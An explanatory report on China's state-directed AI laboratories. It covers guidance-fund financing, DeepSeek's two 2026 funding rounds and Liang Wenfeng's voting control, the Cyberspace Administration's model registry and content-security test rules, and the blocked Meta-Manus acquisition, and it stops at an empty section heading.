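# State-directed AI laboratories in China: funding, models, military decision systems and safety

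## What state direction means in Chinese AI

China's government founds artificial intelligence (AI) research institutes, controls telephone companies that train their own models, buys shares in private AI developers, decides which chatbots may open to the public, and orders software for its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). But most of the country's strongest models come from private companies. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, gives a partial list of the top Chinese developers of open models, which consists of five companies and no government institutes: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai.

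The subject raises two questions: how much of China's AI the state directs, and how that direction affects what developers build, who uses it and how carefully it is tested. Common labels such as "state-backed" help little with either, because they cover everything from an army academy to a start-up with a 1 percent state shareholder.

### How developers make a model

Nearly all these systems are large models, which English speakers usually call foundation models. They are neural networks that learn from broad data and serve many tasks. Each has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. To train a language model, a computer feeds the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this for the rest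 of the data. According to Luong, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has 1 trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

Many Chinese models use only part of the network for any one token. One of Alibaba's Qwen models has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its 1 trillion. Comparisons of model size require both numbers, because the total largely determines how much memory a model needs and the number used per token largely determines how much computation each token takes.

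After this stage, a model can continue a text but does not reliably solve problems. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

People compare the results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores strongly influence which companies count as frontier developers, meaning those whose models are at or near the best in the world at the time. Many of the high scores in Luong's list are self-reported.

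An open-weight model is one whose parameters (or "weights") anyone can download and run on their own machines. Luong points out that most models described as open are open only in this sense, since their developers don't release the training data. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities. DeepSeek trained smaller models, of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on step-by-step reasoning from its own R1 model. American developers have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission.

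### Five ties between the state and a developer

Among civilian laboratories, public institutes have the closest ties to the state. Central or local government founds them and pays most of their costs. The best known are the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by the Berlin research institute MERICS, reports that a third, Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, belongs to the national laboratory system and builds computing platforms for military-civil fusion. Military-civil fusion is the policy of moving technology and suppliers between the civilian economy and the armed forces. The overview describes state-backed laboratories like Shanghai's as frontrunners in advanced AI, but also reports that most Chinese developers of language models rely mainly on private funding. Both can be true, since a laboratory can lead in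 research without producing the models that people use most.

The next group is state-owned companies, such as China Mobile and China Telecom, two national telephone carriers that also sell computing power. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) holds the central government's stakes in such companies, and provinces and cities have their own commissions. *China's AI Policies*, a 2026 draft survey by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, explains that these commissions influence a company's strategy as shareholders rather than as regulators. In October 2026 the government opened China National Data Group to develop data resources, which brought the number of companies under direct central administration to 100, according to Global Times' *China establishes National Data Group in Xiong'an*.

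Private companies with state shareholders are harder to classify, as DeepSeek shows. It long refused outside capital but held its first external fundraising in 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). By November, its investors included China Mobile and China Telecom, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. China Mobile contributed about 7.7 percent of the money in an investment vehicle that owns 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, which gives it an indirect stake of roughly 1.3 percent, far short of control.

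Jernite and colleagues count as state-owned any company that has received direct or indirect government investment, even if the government is a minority shareholder. DeepSeek became state-owned in 2026 by this definition, but not by the more usual one, which requires government control.

For other private companies, the state is only a regulator. DeepSeek was one of them until 2026. Alibaba, the listed e-commerce and cloud group behind Qwen, also fits at the parent-company level, although state bodies hold token stakes in some of its subsidiaries.

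Finally, the PLA has its own universities and academies. The National University of Defense Technology in Changsha trains officers and runs large research programmes in computing, and the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing works on doctrine and technology.

The term "state-directed laboratory" covers AI research bodies that the state founded, mainly funds or controls. They include bodies in institutes, state-owned companies and the military. The term excludes private developers that have a small state shareholder or merely obey the law.

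### Who gives the instructions

Besides SASAC, seven kinds of body matter most.

- The State Council is China's cabinet; it issues national AI policies and directs the ministries.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology runs state research programmes and houses the office that carries out the 2017 AI plan.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning commission, prepares the five-year plans and coordinates the "AI Plus" initiative.
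- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees manufacturing, telecommunications and software.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China polices online content and keeps the model registry, which public-facing generative AI services must enter before launch.
- The Central Military Commission, under Xi Jinping's chairmanship, commands the PLA.
- City and district governments found institutes, court companies and subsidize computing.

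Some local governments have opened offices dedicated to AI. Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, opened one in December 2025. An official there told Xinhua, the state news agency, that the bureau would deal with "fragmented management, scattered resources" in the industry (*Local Chinese governments establish dedicated AI departments*).

Authority over AI is fragmented in Beijing. China sent the foreign ministry, the science ministry, the planning commission, the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry and a Communist Party foreign-affairs body to the 2024 US-China talks on AI, according to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds the security ministries and the PLA as bodies with a stake, and concludes that none of them has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. It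 finds much the same gap in Washington. China also has no single AI law. The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies have issued separate rules for particular technologies, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. The State Council put broader AI legislation on its 2026 agenda, however, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda*.

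### What the three national plans contain

The State Council released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, before today's kind of language model existed. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives the plan's targets in three steps.

| Year | Aim for the technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
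| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies lead the world | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading overall; China is the main global centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

The industry figures are easier to check than technological leadership. Meta-Guide's *China's Accelerated Rise in AI Power and Global Competition*, which is not a strong source, puts the core AI industry above 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. If that is right, China passed the 2030 figure five years early, but this would not settle whether Chinese technology leads the world.

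The plan acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It gave the market the leading role, with companies choosing the technical route and government handling planning, support, security and regulation. The plan was public and included military uses from the start, alongside uses in hospitals and farming. A separate section on military-civilian integration called for AI to support command and decision-making, defence equipment and "military deduction", the translators' term for roughly war-gaming.

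By August 2025 the emphasis had moved from inventing AI to using it. In its "AI Plus" policy, translated in full in CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), the State Council calls for AI in six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's welfare, governance and international cooperation. It wants new smart devices and agents to pass 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, with a full "intelligent economy" by 2035. The text does not explain how to measure penetration. If a phone with an AI assistant counts, these targets could be much easier to reach than they sound.

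Two other parts of AI Plus directly affect the developers. The State Council backs open-source AI and encourages universities to give students credit for contributing to it. It also promises more "patient capital" and better ways to assess state investments in AI and share their risks. AI Plus does not mention the armed forces.

China's national legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, in March 2026. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI in it, up from six in the previous plan. In EUCLERA's English text, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the AI chapters cover national computing clusters, government purchases of computing services, training data, agents, robots, algorithm registration and a system for managing risk throughout an AI product's life. The military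 chapters commit the state to developing "unmanned, intelligent combat forces" faster and to improving the channel through which the armed forces adopt civilian technology.

Some press coverage made the plan sound more drastic on AI than it is. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) links the phrase "extraordinary measures" to AI and quantum technology. In the plan's chapter on core technologies, the corresponding words apply to chips, machine tools, basic software and a few other weak points in China's supply chains. The next section covers AI, under frontier research, in milder language.

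The plan is similarly restrained about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, with only a single phrase about exploring pathways towards "general AI". Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, notes in the DigiChina forum that the Chinese term leans towards "general-purpose", meaning useful for many tasks, and Luong reads it the same way. A Chinese document about "general AI" may therefore be about AI for factories rather than machines that rival people, and one has to look at the particular project to know.

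Five-year plans bind government bodies. Ministries and localities must write their own work plans to match, and central funds go first to the tasks in the plan, as Jernite and colleagues describe. Private companies have no such duty. In the new plan, the government promises leading companies more freedom over technical approaches, partners and spending when they carry out state research projects. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees this as an admission that a much larger share of research breakthroughs comes from state universities and institutes in China than in the United States, and that Chinese companies do not make good use of them.

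### Orders and incentives

It is debatable whether any of this should be called direction. Charles Sun, a fellow at the Yale School of Management, argues in the same forum that the state arranges subsidies and public purchasing so that going along with its goals is the cheapest option, but does not tell firms which models to build or which chips to use. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, adapted its models to Chinese chips before the 15th plan was final because this had become a practical requirement for winning large public contracts. Sun describes DeepSeek's release of R1's weights as a commercial bet, made by a company short of computing power, that happened to suit the government. Luong discusses some of the same material under the heading "State-Directed Open AI", but leaves open whether the Chinese approach reflects a real preference or an adaptation to US limits on chip exports.

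The number of developers supports Sun's view. Jernite and colleagues found that since the start of 2025, 15 organizations in China and four in the United States have published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The count excludes American companies that keep their weights private, so it measures how crowded the field is, not how strong. A government that picked its champions and told them what to build would probably not produce so many rivals doing similar things.

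The lack of orders is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because a company that works out what officials want before they ask leaves no order for an outsider to find. For each tie between a lab and the state, it is more useful to ask whether a state body can choose a project, pay for it, stop it or use the result. Officials can do most of these at a public institute. A 1.3 percent stake in DeepSeek would not ordinarily let China Mobile choose the company's next model. But the Cyberspace Administration can keep a DeepSeek chatbot off the Chinese market, and any PLA unit can download the model's weights.

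## How public money reaches AI developers

Public money reaches private AI developers in China mainly as investment. The state puts capital into funds that buy shares in companies, and the companies spend the money on chips, data centres and salaries. Cities add smaller amounts through cash rewards and discounts on computing. Buying shares makes the state a part-owner, so it matters how large its stake is and whether its shares carry voting rights.

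### From the finance ministry to a start-up

Public money usually reaches AI developers through government guidance funds, which are state-seeded investment funds that buy shares in companies to serve policy goals. China had 2,178 of them at the end of 2024, with 7.7 trillion yuan (about $1.1 trillion) in committed capital, according to figures from the research firm Zero2IPO cited in Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Investors have promised this money but may not have paid it all in. Excluding infrastructure funds, the total is 6.44 trillion yuan. Nearly a quarter of guidance-fund capital went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023.

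The 100-billion-yuan national venture capital guidance fund of 2025 shows how a yuan travels:

1. The finance ministry and the planning commission launch the national fund.
2. The national fund seeds three regional funds, for the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the Hong Kong-Shenzhen bay. Each has registered capital of roughly 30 to 47 billion yuan.
3. The regional funds seed smaller sub-funds, which private venture capital firms typically run.
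4. The sub-funds buy shares in companies.

The government wants the fund to attract a trillion yuan of regional and private capital over its lifetime, or ten yuan for every yuan from the central government.

Most of these funds are partnerships. A general partner manages the fund and chooses the investments, while limited partners supply the money and normally stay out of decisions. Guidance funds often invest as limited partners, but Wang reports that they are more involved in decisions than most Western limited partners. Some require the manager to get their approval for every decision, and some veto companies or pick them directly.

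Besides the venture fund, two national funds matter for AI. One is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", which invests in chips and has raised money three times. The other is the National AI Industry Investment Fund (the national AI fund).

| Fund | Start | Size (billion yuan) | Main targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Big Fund, phase 1 | 2014 | 138.7 | Chipmakers and their suppliers |
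| Big Fund, phase 2 | 2019 | 204 | Chipmakers and their suppliers |
| Big Fund, phase 3 | 2024 | 344 | Chipmaking equipment, materials and AI chips |
| National AI fund | January 2025 | 60 | Young companies, from computing and data to robots and self-driving cars |
| National venture capital guidance fund | 2025 | 100 | Start-ups in chips, quantum technology, biopharma, AI and other priority sectors |

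The Big Fund's capital came mostly from the finance ministry and China Development Bank, a state bank that lends for policy purposes. The finance ministry, local government and state-owned banks funded the third phase, according to the Financial Times' *DeepSeek nears $45bn valuation as China’s ‘Big Fund’ leads investment talks*. The industry and finance ministries set up the national AI fund days after Washington tightened its controls on chip exports. Part of the AI fund's 60 billion yuan comes from the Big Fund's third phase, so adding the amounts in the table would count some money twice. The central government has still committed far more to chips than to the companies that train models.

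Provinces and cities run their own guidance funds, and state-owned companies buy shares with their own cash. A start-up can have several of these investors. Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou, was little known until the industry ministry published guidelines on humanoid robots in November 2023. It then quickly raised nearly 1 billion yuan from Shenzhen Capital Group, the state-backed China Internet Investment Fund and private companies. Investment funds from Beijing and Shanghai invested later.

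### Why patient money becomes impatient

Guidance funds nominally invest for 15 to 20 years, but Wang finds that by the time their money reaches a company, the investors often want results in three to five years.

Local officials are one reason companies can favor quick projects over longer research. They change posts every three to five years, and their promotion depends on the results they can show by then. Many also require a company to bring money back to the local economy in some form, which can push it into short-term local projects.

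The private managers further down the chain worry instead about getting their money out. According to *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026), a note from the data company PitchBook, the median Chinese AI company that went public or was sold in 2025 had taken nearly ten years to do so, up from five or six in the late 2010s. Chinese venture funds rarely last that long, so their managers protect themselves with redemption clauses, which make a company buy back an investor's shares with interest if it misses a target, such as a date for listing on a stock exchange. Wang reports that more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain such a clause, and that the founder is personally liable in about two-thirds of cases. Such an investment works much like a loan, and a founder who may have to repay it has good reason to avoid research with an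 uncertain payoff.

### City subsidies and computing vouchers

City and district governments also pay developers without taking shares. Some reward developers for registering models with the Cyberspace Administration. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million yuan to 5 million between 2023 and 2025, according to Qian in *China’s AI Landscape*. Dozens of cities in five rich provinces and municipalities pay between 500,000 and 5 million yuan per registration. Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for a foundation model trained on more than 10 billion tokens. That threshold is low, since Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 3,600 times as many tokens.

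Several local governments also issue compute vouchers, which cover part of a company's bill for rented computing time. These vouchers help small developers most, because computing can be their largest expense.

These sums matter to a start-up but make little difference to a frontier developer. Xuhui's top reward, about $715,000, is more than the roughly $535,000 MiniMax reported spending on rented computing to train its M1 model. But such reported costs usually cover one successful training run and leave out salaries and failed experiments. DeepSeek's fundraising in 2026 was in the tens of billions of yuan.

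Many local governments cite the number of models registered in their area as a sign of innovation, but they also pay companies to register, which distorts the number. Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang account for over 80 percent of filed models. Talent and wealth explain part of that concentration, but Qian suspects that companies file some models where subsidies are offered. The registry is therefore a less reliable guide to where the best work happens than to where companies file.

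### How much of the investment comes from the state

State-affiliated investors supplied just under 79 percent of the committed capital in China's private-equity market in 2021 and more than 90 percent in 2025, according to data from Zerone cited in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). These figures cover all industries, not just AI. Wang puts the state-affiliated share of new contributions to funds in 2024 at 82 percent.

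The state's share grew partly because other investors left. Foreign funds pulled back under political pressure from Washington and Beijing, new rules on wealth management products cut off a large source of private Chinese money, and venture fundraising in 2024 was the lowest in almost a decade. Because the total shrank, the state's larger share doesn't by itself mean that it is spending more.

The state looks much less dominant in PitchBook's count of deals. Tng and George found that government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. Fortune (2026) correctly describes this as a roughly 15-fold increase, but PitchBook recorded 1,013 Chinese AI deals in 2025, so the state took part in about one in seven at most. The true share may be lower, because the PitchBook note probably counts some deals more than once in its figures by type of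 investor. It lists more than 1,200 deals with venture capital firms in 2025, which exceeds the total for all AI deals.

The state supplies 90 percent of the money in Zerone's data but appears in only a seventh of the deals in PitchBook's because the two sources cover different industries and measure different stages of investment. Zerone tracks who puts money into funds, and PitchBook tracks who buys shares in companies. When a city's guidance fund backs a private venture firm and the firm invests in a start-up, Zerone can count the money as the state's while PitchBook records a private investor. Neither figure is a good measure of state control.

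PitchBook's data also contain at least one doubtful entry, a $700 million DeepSeek round in August 2025. Every other account dates the company's first outside funding to 2026.

### DeepSeek's two rounds

DeepSeek has published no figures for either of its fundraising rounds, but they can be reconstructed fairly well from company registry records, a stock-exchange filing and press reports.

In May 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people with knowledge of the talks, reported that the Big Fund was seeking to lead the first round at a valuation of about $45 billion. Fortune then named the fund as the lead investor. This would have been the first time the fund publicly backed a developer of language models.

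DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was the largest backer of its first funding round, contributing about 20 billion of roughly 50 billion yuan (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). In July the company registry listed two new shareholders. The national AI fund directly held about 0.28 percent. An investment partnership for the other outside investors, including the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, held about 8.52 percent (Eastmoney, 2026, *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股*). Some of the national AI fund's capital came from the Big Fund, the state's semiconductor investment fund, so a little Big Fund money may have reached DeepSeek indirectly.

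The best source for DeepSeek's valuation is a filing by Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker with a tiny indirect stake in the company. According to AsiaOne, Korrun disclosed that a fund had paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265 percent of DeepSeek, which implies a valuation of about 351 billion yuan. At that valuation, the national AI fund's 0.28 percent stake was worth about 980 million yuan. This is close to the figure in a Wall Street Journal report that the fund invested about $150 million, or roughly 1 billion yuan, which the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal relays in *DeepSeek完成首輪融資 估值在中國AI新創企業中最高*.

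Jiang's source put DeepSeek's value higher, at about 400 billion yuan, but the registry fits the lower figure better. Tencent reportedly invested 10 billion yuan for just over a third of the partnership, so the whole partnership was worth about 30 billion. If that 30 billion bought 8.52 percent of DeepSeek, the company was worth roughly 350 billion.

The second round, in the autumn, was about twice as large, and state investors played a much bigger part.

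| | First round | Second round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money raised | about 50 billion yuan | about 105.5 billion yuan |
| Value of DeepSeek | about 351 billion yuan | about 615.5 billion yuan |
| State share of the money | about 2% | 27%, or "over a fifth" |
| Slice of DeepSeek that state investors bought | about 0.3% | about 3.4% to 4.6% |

The amount raised in the second round is less certain than the table suggests. The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*, a Bloomberg report, puts it at about 100 billion yuan. Yicai Global gives 105.5 billion yuan but notes that the registry filing does not disclose the sum.

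State-linked institutions supplied 27 percent of the money in DeepSeek's second funding round, up from 2 percent in the first, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, whose figures appear in World Journal's *DeepSeek第2輪千億融資 騰訊寧王領跑 引30家投資人入場*. China Mobile and the brokerage CITIC Securities put in 8 billion yuan each, and China Telecom, the investment bank CICC and the insurer China Life also took part. Another World Journal article, *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*, says only that the state's share was over a fifth, which is consistent with the 27 percent figure.

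The new investment of 105.5 billion yuan in DeepSeek, at a company value of 615.5 billion, buys 17.1 percent of the company, close to the 17.3 percent in the registry. State investors bought about 4.6 percent of DeepSeek if they supplied 27 percent of that money, or 3.4 percent if they supplied exactly a fifth. Adding the national AI fund's existing stake, which the new shares diluted to about 0.23 percent, brings the state's total to between 3.7 and 4.9 percent.

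That range covers only investors that the reports label as state-linked. It leaves out state money in the private venture funds that also invested, and The Information lists SMIC, a chipmaker that the Big Fund helped build, among the chip companies. A broader definition would give a higher number, but people outside those funds can't easily tell how much higher.

### Who can vote at DeepSeek

In DeepSeek's first funding round, all but one of the outside investors had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, with no voting rights and a five-year ban on selling, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. The exception, the national AI fund, bought shares in DeepSeek directly and kept its votes. The Wall Street Journal reported that the other investors received priority access to financial information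 and to later rounds, and that DeepSeek checked who was behind each investing fund.

DeepSeek kept this structure for the second round. Liang owns 99 percent of the company that acts as the new partnership's general partner, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权*. China Mobile and China Telecom thus share in DeepSeek's profits but can't vote. World Journal reports that some state investors stayed out because they would not invest through the partnership, and that those who joined had almost no room to negotiate.

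Reports differ on how much of DeepSeek Liang owned before outside investors bought in. 陳, in *DeepSeek註冊資本大增50%！梁文鋒持股從1%變34%*, gives 84.29 percent, and the Financial Times gives 89.5 percent. The Financial Times figure is probably correct, because diluting it by the new shares from both rounds gives almost exactly the 67.42 percent or so that ITHome reports for Liang's holding after the second round. Liang also controls the two partnerships, which together hold about 24 percent. If voting rights are proportional to shares, Liang controls roughly 92 percent of the votes and the national AI fund 0.23 percent.

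Few founders could get the terms DeepSeek did. It had more willing investors than shares to sell, so it could turn down a state fund that wanted a say in the company. A start-up with no other source of money has to accept the state fund's local investment targets and buyback clause. State capital probably influences weaker companies more than strong ones, even though the strong ones receive far larger sums.

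### Whether the money is well spent

Some state investors have made large paper gains. The second round valued DeepSeek's existing shares at 510 billion yuan, about 45 percent more than a few months earlier, which raised the value of the national AI fund's 980 million yuan investment to about 1.4 billion. Zhipu (Z.ai), which Chen also identifies as having state investors, was worth $6.6 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and $95 billion in June. But a fund's return depends on all its holdings, and these are two of the most successful companies in the industry.

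Wang's assessment is broader. It draws on published figures and a few weeks of interviews in China with venture capitalists, former employees of state-owned companies, financial advisers and start-up staff. Wang concludes that the system is inefficient at earning returns but remarkably effective at building industries.

The evidence of waste is strong for data centres. Localities proposed more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside the western provinces where the central government wanted them. Many centres have stood idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and developers have scrapped more than 100 projects. The planning commission has since tightened its approval rules. China also had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, many of them nearly identical, and Robin Li, the head of Baidu, called the contest between them "a significant waste of resources". Wang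 also mentions that about 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered in two years, but this is weaker evidence because many of them may never have done serious AI work or received public money.

Wang uses electric cars to argue for the benefits of subsidies. About 500 ventures started with the help of subsidies between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 later closed. The survivors had learned to build cars very cheaply, and in 2025 BYD sold 38 percent more battery-electric cars than Tesla. Wang sees the same pattern in AI, where competition cut the price of using Chinese models by more than 90 percent. Usage on China's public clouds in the first half of 2025 was nearly five times that of all of 2024.

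The comparison with the car industry works better for robots than for language models. Unitree raised large sums from state funds soon after the ministry's guidelines. DeepSeek, whose cheap models put heavy pressure on its rivals' prices, relied on money from Liang's hedge fund until 2026. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which also joined the price war, were large businesses long before it began. Guidance funds are unlikely to have caused the price war, since so many of its main participants had other sources of money. Exports differ too, because BYD earns money on every car it sells abroad, while a foreign company can use an open-weight model without paying its developer.

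Wang doesn't compare companies that received state money with similar companies that did not, so the evidence can't show how many of the successes would have happened without it. The waste is easier to attribute to the state when officials chose the projects, as they often did with data centres.

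## How the state steers companies it does not own

Chinese officials have a good deal of power over AI developers in which the state holds no stake. They can demand help for the intelligence services, keep a chatbot off the market, turn away foreign investors, cancel a sale, stop researchers from travelling and delay a stock listing. In most known cases, officials used these powers to stop a company from doing something rather than to tell it what to build.

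### Duties to help the state

The broadest duties come from two 2017 laws, which Remler (2026) of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains in *Red Lines*. The National Intelligence Law obliges all organizations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts", and the Cybersecurity Law requires cooperation with the security services. Rules on algorithms and generative AI from 2022 and 2023 also give authorities access to training data and model parameters.

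On paper, an intelligence officer could ask a chatbot company for a user's conversations or for an engineer's help. Such requests would normally be secret, so outsiders can't tell whether AI developers receive them, or how often.

More is known about the duty to protect sensitive data. In September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration investigated whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had broken data-security laws, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, had accused both of secretly passing their own users' requests to Claude and training on its answers. Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims* reports that Anthropic counted more than 23 million exchanges from Moonshot between May and July and 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days. Some involved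 police records or footage from cameras near military sites.

The regulator summoned all seven companies that Anthropic had named, then sent officials to the offices of DeepSeek and Moonshot to question executives and staff, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which relies on unnamed sources. If the article is right, officials could gain access to two leading developers within about two weeks, but they seem to have learned of the traffic from an American company's report.

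### How a chatbot gets onto the registry

The model registry grew out of a milder rule. From March 2022, companies had to file details of their recommendation algorithms, which choose what users see, within ten working days *after* launch. The generative AI rules of July 2023 use nearly the same wording, but officials set up a second and much stricter filing beside the old one. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced the procedure together from Chinese documents and from interviews with lawyers in the spring of 2024. (Bit Wise is the pseudonym of a contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk.)

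1. The company files its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. This is largely a formality, and many products need nothing more.
2. For a generative service open to the public, the company makes a second filing. It hands over a report on its own security tests, the user agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. It creates test accounts so that the provincial cyberspace office can try the model before launch. Some lawyers said that the regulator hires outside agencies to do this.
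4. If the answers don't satisfy the testers, the company fine-tunes the model, meaning that it trains it a little further on chosen examples, and they test it again. This can take several rounds.
5. The regulator accepts the filing and the service can open.

Registration usually takes two to five months from filing, according to Qian's study of the registry, which also covers local rewards for filing. Once live, a product must display its model name and filing number, according to Digital Policy Alert. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model only has to register the app with a local office. Cui (2025) gives 64 filings for December 2023. By the end of February 2026, companies had filed 796 services and registered 481 such apps. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, confirm that the double filing is still in force.

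Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Zhang, who studies Chinese regulation, reports that lawyers see many firms now merely registering their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment found that officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with the model. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan. An agency that tests a product before launch and can keep it off the market is issuing licences, even if it uses another name for them.

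The government publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't easily tell how often it uses that power. Companies also never formally fail; they adjust the model and try again. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in May 2024, of which about 45 percent had registered, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have planned a public launch. The lawyers also said the procedure kept changing. One said that the agency was struggling with the number of filings and was considering full checks only for high-risk models, so filing may be easier today than it was in 2024.

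### What a chatbot must refuse

The rules require AI systems to "reflect socialist core values" and to refuse to generate content that "subverts state power". These phrases are hard for engineers to apply, so a draft national standard of May 2024 turned them into lists and numbers. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, explains the draft in detail.

The draft names 31 risks in five categories and treats political content most strictly. Developers filter their training data for these risks, then monitor what users type and what the model answers. They also keep two banks of test questions, which they update monthly. They use the first to test whether the model gives acceptable answers across the 31 risks. The second contains questions on politics and discrimination, and the model must decline to answer more than 95 percent of them.

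NetEase, a technology company, recommends aiming for at least 97 percent and using 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of the 2,000 in the draft, because provincial officials often want more than the standard requires. NetEase sells compliance services, so it has a reason to make the rules sound demanding.

Developers run these tests themselves, and the draft doesn't require them to try to trick the model with indirect questions. The officials' own tests, in steps 3 and 4 above, check the model's answers but not its training data. An anonymous tech worker in Beijing argued that companies may use forbidden training data and hide it.

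### Foreign money and the Manus order

In April 2026, the planning commission and other agencies told several private technology firms to reject American capital in funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it, according to Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026). According to Reuters' *China to curb US investment in tech companies, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), the firms included Moonshot and another model developer, StepFun, and regulators had decided on similar limits for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The guidance probably makes start-ups more dependent on Chinese funds, which get most of their capital from state-affiliated investors.

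The agencies were reacting to the sale of Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it laid off staff in China and became a Singapore company. Meta bought the company that December for more than $2 billion.

Chinese authorities opened an inquiry soon after Meta's deal to acquire Manus. In March 2026 they called Manus's two founders to Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). On 27 April the planning commission prohibited the acquisition and told all parties to withdraw (BNN Bloomberg, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026). The one-line notice gave no reasons (Bloomberg Law, *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus*, 2026).

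The order came from the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks. According to the International Bar Association's *The Meta-Manus deal*, the planning commission and the commerce ministry jointly lead these reviews, which cover both direct and indirect investment in China, and investors in sensitive fields must file before they close a deal. In this case, officials applied the rules to a company that had already left China and a purchase that had already closed.

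Chinese officials got the reversal they wanted. By June, early investors including Tencent and the venture firms HSG and ZhenFund were planning to buy Manus back for $2 billion, and the company was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that Manus announced in August that it was independent again. Manus told some users that it would delete everything they had generated since Meta took over on 29 December, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Having the founders in China presumably gave officials leverage that a one-line notice to a Singapore company would not have given them.

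Besides Manus, authorities investigated several other AI start-ups for possible export-control violations, and in June they tightened the rules on overseas deals, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*.

### Permission to travel

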